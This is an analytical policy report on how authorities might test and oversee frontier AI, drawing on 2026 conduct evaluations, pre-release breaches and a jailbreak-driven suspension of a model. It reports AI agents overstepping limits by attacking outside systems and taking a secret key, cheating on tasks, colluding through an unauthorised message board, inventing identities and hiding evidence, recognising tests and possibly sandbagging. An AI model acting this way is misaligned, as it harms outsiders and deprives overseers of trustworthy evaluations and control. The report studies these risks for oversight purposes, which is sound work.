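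The most serious doubt concerns the use of simulated targets. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test provides little evidence about the danger to real ones. But its identifications were unreliable: it described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others, and it once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had miscounted the characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had made a similar claim about real people in July, calling them "personas" while attacking them.

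Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it thinks its targets are fake, and never when it thinks they are real. If it mistakes real targets for fake ones 1% of the time, it will attack real targets 0.3% of the time. An authority would therefore want to know both how often a model attacks and how often it makes this mistake.

### Opposite results from different scenarios

OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra behaved more as its developer and users intend. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in more than half the runs, and Astra never did. Apollo Research tested whether the models would falsify data in a simulated research task.

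| Test | Misconduct counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: hacking task with internet access | Delivering malicious code to outsiders | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: hacking task with a planted target | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: work tasks with a barrier | Trying to get round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: office software | Unintended results, such as unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
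| Apollo Research: research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI: replayed staff coding tasks | Serious misconduct flagged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

An authority would have worried more about Astra if it relied on UK AISI's test, and more about GPT-5.6 Sol if it relied on any of the others. Both conclusions could be right for the situations tested. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and the effect of that training may have carried over better to a planted target than to a long attack on outsiders. How testers choose scenarios can also favour one model. UK AISI chose the ten scenarios that most provoked Astra, and a separate set that had provoked GPT-5.6 Sol.

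Even for a single model, the measured rate of attacks depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in half of the runs in which every permitted route fails, and never otherwise. Its overall rate is 30% if the permitted routes are blocked in 60% of runs, but 3% if they are blocked in 6%. A 5% limit would therefore stop the model in the first case and pass it in the second, even though it behaves the same way in both.

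Making the simulation more realistic may also change the rate. UK AISI found misconduct in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier version of its test, which OpenAI described in Astra's system card. The institute then made the simulation more realistic, among other changes, and reported misconduct in 29.2% of runs. Under a legal limit of 20%, Astra would have passed the earlier version and failed the later one.

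On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations that covered how to design such tests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Even the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question can change a score. The company also objects to judging safety by how often a model refuses, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people in crisis. It recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A conduct threshold that ignored needless refusals would reward developers for making their models less useful.

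Anthropic also argues that single-prompt tests miss harm that develops over a conversation. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user asks for help with a romance scam in stages, presenting it as help for a widowed relative, and no single question looks harmful. Anthropic has another AI model play the user, and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. If a model answered 1% of messages badly, and its errors were independent, it would fail about 10% of ten-message conversations, so a rule that allowed "a 2% failure rate" would have to specify whether it meant messages or conversations.

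### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to have grown. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental training run in which it rose from 2% to 20.6%. A year later, Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting was 27.7%. The scenarios differed between the two years, so the figures do not form a single trend.

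Apollo had only three days with Astra. It said that because the period was so short and the model's awareness of being tested was high, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. That warning applies to the most striking improvement in the table, the fall from 36% to 0.17%.

Models showed awareness of being tested less often in tasks that resembled ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with an AI model simulating the tools, and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When several models did the original work, the rate was 0.76%. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness alone is less likely to explain Astra's better result, at least on these tasks.

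All of these figures are based on what a model writes in its reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what it has recognised or how it will act. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring changes in model behaviour, summarises two findings. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A 50.6% awareness rate therefore does not make half the runs worthless.

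The true rate could also be higher than the measured rate. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. When UK AISI's software analysed whole transcripts, it sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation, so the institute began to check each message separately.

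An authority might consider refusing to accept conduct tests that a model too often recognises as tests, but this would require a stable way to measure awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The choice of model used to produce the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, and could change which model ranked as most aware. Prompts that measured awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

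### Why awareness weakens a clean result more

Suppose a dangerous model breaks the rules in 20% of runs when it does not recognise the test, and never when it does. If it recognises none of the runs as tests, it has about a 1% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation, so a clean result is strong evidence of good conduct. If it recognises half the runs, that chance rises to 12%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance rises to 67%, and a clean result is very weak evidence.

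A bad result is more reliable evidence than a good one. A model trying to look safe has no reason to attack someone during a test it has recognised, so a violation is unlikely to be staged for the testers. However, as Astra's case illustrates, a model may behave carelessly because it treats its surroundings as unreal. An authority should therefore check an alarming result for this explanation before acting on it. Even if the explanation is correct, the model has still disobeyed its instructions, as Souly and colleagues point out.

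*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that today's assessments are not yet critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its author was unsure whether the same methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

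### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic's Risk Report, a person might instruct a model to do this, or a model might do it on its own to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. If a dangerous model did this, it would score below an official threshold and look the same as a harmless one.

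Before most of this evidence existed, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. Deliberate underperformance is one reason this still holds. An authority relying on a low score would need evidence on whether the model can underperform without detection and whether it does so unprompted. OpenAI reported that Astra could do so when researchers told it to, which does not show that it does so unprompted. The AI Security Institute has compared ten methods of detecting such behaviour in a controlled exercise. Until a method proves reliable, a low score supports less confidence than a high one, particularly for a model that often recognises tests.

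### What a conduct threshold could measure

A simple conduct threshold would ban a model that even once commits a specified act, such as attacking a stranger's software. Like the rule based on a single completed run of The Last Ones, this would get stricter with every extra test. Limiting the rate of such acts avoids that problem, but the measured rate depends on the scenarios tested. Requiring each model to behave better than its predecessor would not always give a clear answer, since Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the six tests in the table and worse on the other.

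A low rate of misconduct is not necessarily safe. In the replayed staff tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. If Astra did a million similar tasks a day, that rate would produce about 630 flags a day. OpenAI uses this severity level for acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. None of the flags indicated a broader harmful plan, so most such acts would do limited damage. But if one in 10,000 flagged acts caused a major accident, such an accident would happen about every 16 days.

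An authority could derive the limit on a model's misconduct from the harm it will accept. Suppose it tolerates ten serious incidents a year, a model does a million risky tasks a year, and monitoring stops 99% of the misconduct. The model could then misbehave in at most 0.1% of those tasks, because a million × 0.1% × 1% is ten. If use grew tenfold, the limit would fall to 0.01%. The authority would need the developer's figures for use and monitoring, and would need to update the limit as they changed.

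Testing against such low limits takes many runs. If a model behaves well in all 500 runs of a test, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation, and even those would cover only the kinds of scenario the testers had thought of.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

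A developer can act on conduct tests without settling these questions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to the kind of attack UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

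OpenAI had not published a numerical limit that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. It had released GPT-6 Astra even though the system card disclosed misconduct in 60 of the 499 runs (12%) that UK AISI did with the classifiers off. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have become more cautious in the weeks between the two decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a competitor with a similar model would not know whether to hold it back.

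OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that, according to the company, the public version had stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests and users needed extra vetting for wider access. Those protections mainly address misuse by people. An authority would need both versions' results on the same scenarios to judge whether the conduct problem had also been fixed. It could require developers to share these results whenever they withhold a model because of its conduct, which would also alert it to withheld models that are still used inside the company.

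OpenAI has moved some conduct tests earlier. Since the summer of 2026, Astra-class models have had to pass them before staff can use the models widely as coding agents. An authority concerned about internal deployment could ask for the same, but it would have to decide what counts as a pass.

### More realistic tests, internal states and monitoring

Testers have responded to evaluation awareness partly by making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company. OpenAI checked its replayed tasks by having an AI judge pick the original from each pair of records. The judge picked Astra's replay as the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When realistic tests involve real systems, a model that misbehaves can harm outsiders. Ryan reports that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests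 that give models internet access.

Testers could rely less on what a model writes if they examined its internal states. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This is promising, but the researchers had created the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for. Official testers would also need access to the model's internals. Companies do not usually give outsiders this access, so a law would probably have to require it.

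Monitoring after release measures conduct in real use, so nobody has to choose the scenarios. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of Astra's tool use to outside users. However, it found that Astra's reasoning reveals misconduct less often than earlier models' reasoning did, and warned that a similar decline in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct. Monitoring also finds some harm only after it has happened, and it cannot cover copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. An authority could allow only a limited release at first and make wider access depend on the number of confirmed serious cases per million tasks. Outside auditors could check a sample of the records that the monitor had cleared.

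## Incidents that occurred before release

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into real organisations' systems while their developers were still training or testing them, during work that should have stayed inside a closed environment. Monitoring after release comes too late to prevent such harm. Most of the tests and rules described so far are based on the assumption that an authority should step in shortly before release, and these incidents are the best evidence on whether that is the right time.

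### The stage each model had reached

| Incident | Model and stage | Who noticed, and when an authority knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, from April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model, in misconfigured cyber evaluations | Anthropic made the breaches public on 30 July | Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests with internet access |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | An OpenAI agent, probably in testing | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later | By then OpenAI had tightened its research environments because of the Hugging Face breach |
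| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | An OpenAI research model never meant for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, in cyber evaluations | Hugging Face, which had told law enforcement by 16 July | OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and ended all work with the research model on 25 July |
| Real people and organisations, July | Claude Mythos 5, in a UK AISI cyber evaluation with live internet access | UK AISI, itself a government body | UK AISI stopped the exercise and paused its highest-risk tests |
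| A public chatbot service, 20 September | An OpenAI research model in training | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days |

The Medicare case is the hardest to classify as before or after release. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* attributes the access to an OpenAI agent that bypassed security restrictions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the year's break-ins, including those at governments, as happening during testing, so the Medicare break-in probably did too.

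Some of the models in the table were already on the market. OpenAI was selling a version of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5 in June, which usually accompanies a launch. But developers or official testers were running the models in these incidents, and no case is known to involve a customer using a released product. The released products may have been safer. OpenAI ran its models without the protections on its commercial service to measure their full ability, and concluded in its technical report that those protections would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

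The incidents caused limited harm. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In UK AISI's case, the model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to hide the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Researchers stopped that exercise after about an hour.

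### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run in which they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the company's response did not know what the messages meant.

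On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cyber evaluation. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

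Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. The police therefore knew about the break-in at least four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Requiring developers to report incidents would not have closed that gap, because a company can't report what it has not noticed, so an authority would also need reports from victims.

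According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI in July described the second model involved as "pre-release". In August, OpenAI said that the model behind most of the attack was for internal research and not intended for release. A rule that applies at release would eventually cover a pre-release model, but never a research model like this one.

OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not identify its first Critical model, Astra, until after the breach. The research model therefore did serious damage without reaching that threshold.

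### Whether earlier tests had pointed to this

Some earlier tests had given a general warning of the risk. OpenAI named cheating as a primary cause of the breach, because the agents were looking for ways to pass tasks they could not solve. METR's tests had shown in June that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and UK AISI had published a benchmark in March on whether agents can break out of closed environments. These results gave reason to strengthen containment, but they concerned other models or artificial settings, so they could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

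The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A model that keeps working on an impossible problem has more time, and more reason, to look outside the permitted area. Testers could reduce the risk by giving models an accepted way to give up, although that might hide some of the models' ability.

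OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. It discovered this after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from it. A rule based on how often such attempts occur would also need evidence about false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 training runs showed a similar rise and one of those 50 led to a break-in, stopping all 50 would prevent the break-in but interrupt 49 harmless runs. An authority could reasonably require an investigation each time, but would need stronger evidence to require a long pause.

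The clearest warnings were incidents, especially the unauthorised internet access in May and the takeover of the internal service in late June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. An authority can respond to such incidents without a capability threshold. For example, it could require developers to stop a run and notify the authority whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it.

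### How much these cases can prove

Five cases are too few to estimate how often such incidents happen. The evidence for the Hugging Face case is stronger because the victim detected it independently and CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, checked OpenAI's main findings. For the other four, outsiders know mainly what the developer or tester responsible chose to disclose. Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

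The developers also do not report how many runs had no incident. Five incidents in 5,000 comparable runs might justify halting such testing, while five in 5 million might justify only better monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs, so about 8% of runs were affected (95% interval roughly 4% to 14%). At a rate of 8%, a test of ten runs would show no unsanctioned action about 43% of the time. The figure comes from one evaluation with live internet access and can't be applied to a model doing office work.

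Cyber evaluations produce more of these incidents than most other work would, because testers ask the model to break into systems and often remove its safeguards. The incidents are therefore not evidence that models do more harm before release than after it. But they show that an authority that waits for release before deciding whether to intervene may be too late to prevent harm.

### Acting before internal deployment

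Staff often use a new model well before the public does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. They add that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all address risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the Californian and European rules, applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model bypasses oversight.

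METR had argued for earlier action before these incidents happened, citing the risks of theft, secret misuse by employees, and models acting against their developer's wishes. A company can stop the last two by ending internal use, but the risk of theft remains as long as the trained weights exist. Internal use is therefore easier to reverse than training. METR recommended that developers at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

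This would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The research model caused the breach during an evaluation and had only a small number of users at OpenAI. In October the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge during development. On that view, an authority should first examine the environment in which a model trains and takes its early tests, then review the model again before staff use it widely.

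OpenAI now follows a similar sequence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review between research and internal deployment, and another before release. It also says that training should take place without live internet access. An authority could require this without measuring the model's ability. But in the September incident, a model in training reached an outside chatbot even though OpenAI had tightened its network controls after July. A ban on internet access therefore needs monitoring to detect when it fails.

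### Acting before a large training run

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to develop and require safety guarantees before work on others begins. This would avoid creating a dangerous model that someone could steal. But there would be no model to test yet, so an authority would have to rely on the computing power a developer planned to use and on forecasts from earlier models. If it was wrong, it could block a harmless and useful model.

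OpenAI has proposed a policy between an outright ban and testing at release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

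OpenAI proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers can calculate it during training, so an authority would not have to wait for a finished model. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal does not yet set a threshold for intervention, explain how anyone would enforce the limits, or say what governments would do.

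### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its use to industries where accidents can be severe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing and deploying models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score.

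A developer's top claim about a training run might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support it with narrower claims about containment, monitoring and the ability to stop the run, each backed by test results. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 1,000, or about once every two years at 500 runs a year. If the same flaw can disable both, the rate could approach one in 100, or five a year. A reviewer would therefore have to examine the claim of independence as closely as the test results.

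Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In their performance reviews, managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case and for incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

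Everyone with a veto is inside the company and may share its interest in finishing the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Earlier evidence can become unreliable when a model reaches a new level of ability.

A safety case written in April 2026 would probably not have stopped the run that led to the breach. It would have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet, and OpenAI did not yet know about the flaws that made this false. The safety case would have been useful on 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw evidence against that claim. If a disproved claim had automatically suspended the run, OpenAI would have had to stop 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An authority that adopts safety cases should therefore require developers to report such evidence, suspend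 the run, and resume only after they have corrected the argument.

### What the pauses cost

Developers have shown they can stop training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule introduced with OpenAI's two-week pause in August. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the affected activity is expected to stop. The rule would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, since staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI paused again for 11 days after the September incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

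Stopping quickly limits the damage only if someone gives the order, and it puts the company that stops at a disadvantage. OpenAI complained of a competitive disadvantage and said it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. An authority could reduce the disadvantage by setting the same conditions for pausing at every company. It would also need access to internal records, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company ignored its alerts or had none.

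Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in an NCSC statement that detection after an incident "will not be enough". The UK government plans to amend a cyber security bill to cover near misses as well as serious incidents. Near misses would give officials more cases to learn from, and the events of May and June at OpenAI would be natural examples.

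### Monitoring after release

Other critics of testing at release want more attention to what happens afterwards. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objects to relying on a single laboratory checkpoint for models that officials have labelled "frontier". The research institute calls for audits and for assessments of how deployed systems affect people. It also wants independent researchers, workers and affected communities to take part in oversight, because a group of only government and industry representatives could serve the companies under review.

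Data & Society cites CAISI, the government's own testing centre, in support. CAISI's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* calls monitoring after release, from incident tracking to field studies, "a crucial practice". One reason to monitor is that users can change the model. CFG points to research in which a small amount of extra training removed a model's safeguards, sometimes for as little as $200.

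Monitoring also provides a count of ordinary use, which the incident record lacks. It is weaker for rare disasters, because the first case may already cause the serious harm. Switching a system off may also be harder once other organisations depend on it. According to Qazinform, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, regards the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor that nobody has yet turned into proven engineering.

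### What only a release test can do

Release changes who can use a model and how many people can use it. If one person in 100,000 would try to use it for a serious crime, the expected number of such people is 0.03 among 3,000 employees and 1,000 among 100 million users. Background checks on staff would widen the gap. Safeguards against misuse by outsiders therefore matter most at release, and only a test of the finished product can show how well they work together. Tests during training often leave these safeguards out, as OpenAI's did in July, and monitoring reveals their weaknesses only after someone has exploited them.

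Official testers can also use knowledge that a developer lacks. The AI Security Institute explained in 2024 that state bodies can use national security information in their evaluations. These tests help only if the testers get the model in time. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

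The case for a release test is strongest for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The review before their release is the last chance to prevent misuse by the public. An authority that tested only at earlier stages would lose that chance, and it would have to judge the risk by testing versions of the model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

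## A government suspension based on a test finding

Claude Fable 5 went through a release test of this kind, in which official testers attacked its finished safeguards. The US government still forced it offline three days after launch. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. The order followed the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards, but officials had never published a rule on how serious such a discovery had to be to justify suspending a model.

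### Testing, release and the Amazon report

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests that look harmful. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations among those who tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours trying. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, but some did get past the safeguards. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours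 and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic held that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so it relied on monitoring to catch any that succeeded.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirms both facts. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code.

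The next steps are less certain. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about the problem and that White House officials asked the NSA to help review it. The NSA reportedly replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, which goes much further than anything Anthropic has confirmed.

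### The order of 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware).

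The order is better documented because Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

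Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The link to the jailbreak comes mainly from statements by Sacks and other officials outside the letter.

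Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such work. But the only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may still be consistent with the NSA's reported view, since a strong safeguard can have a weakness. Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through the multi-department review that an ordinary licence application receives, and said the law did not require one.

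### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

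The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, according to which Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

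None of the three commitments includes a number or a test that Fable 5 had to pass. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's public reference to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier, the further testing or the promise of cooperation changed that evaluation, so a competitor that wanted to avoid a similar order would not know which of them to copy.

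### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Fortune reported that Anthropic had made a similar argument to officials on 12 June but did not persuade them.

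The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic ran it on its own product, and the company had spent months warning about how dangerous models of this class could be, as The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* observes. More importantly, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. UK AISI's earlier jailbreak worked first on single exchanges and, after a few days, on longer tasks. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend the Amazon technique in the same way and unlock abilities that other models lack. Testing this would have taken skilled people some days, and when the government issued its order, nobody outside government could tell whether it had been done.

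Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also open to question. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Code that demonstrates a simple flaw may not count as exploit development, but it is closer to it than a request to fix a bug.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the classifier did little to reduce what an attacker could obtain, and its main value was to show that Anthropic could close a reported gap quickly.

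### Why a capability threshold would not have helped

Fable 5's capabilities did not change between 9 and 12 June, so any capability threshold would have produced the same result on both dates. Only the estimate of how well its safeguards worked had changed, so a rule for cases like this needs a threshold for safeguards.

The broader the jailbreak, the more such an estimate should change. Suppose that a model's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests of every kind. A narrow jailbreak that completely defeats them for one kind, which makes up 2% of all harmful requests, would raise the share that succeed from 1% to about 3%. A universal jailbreak would raise it to 100%. An authority might respond to the narrow jailbreak with a deadline for repairs and to the universal one with a suspension. But if other models already answer the 2% freely, the narrow jailbreak adds little harm.

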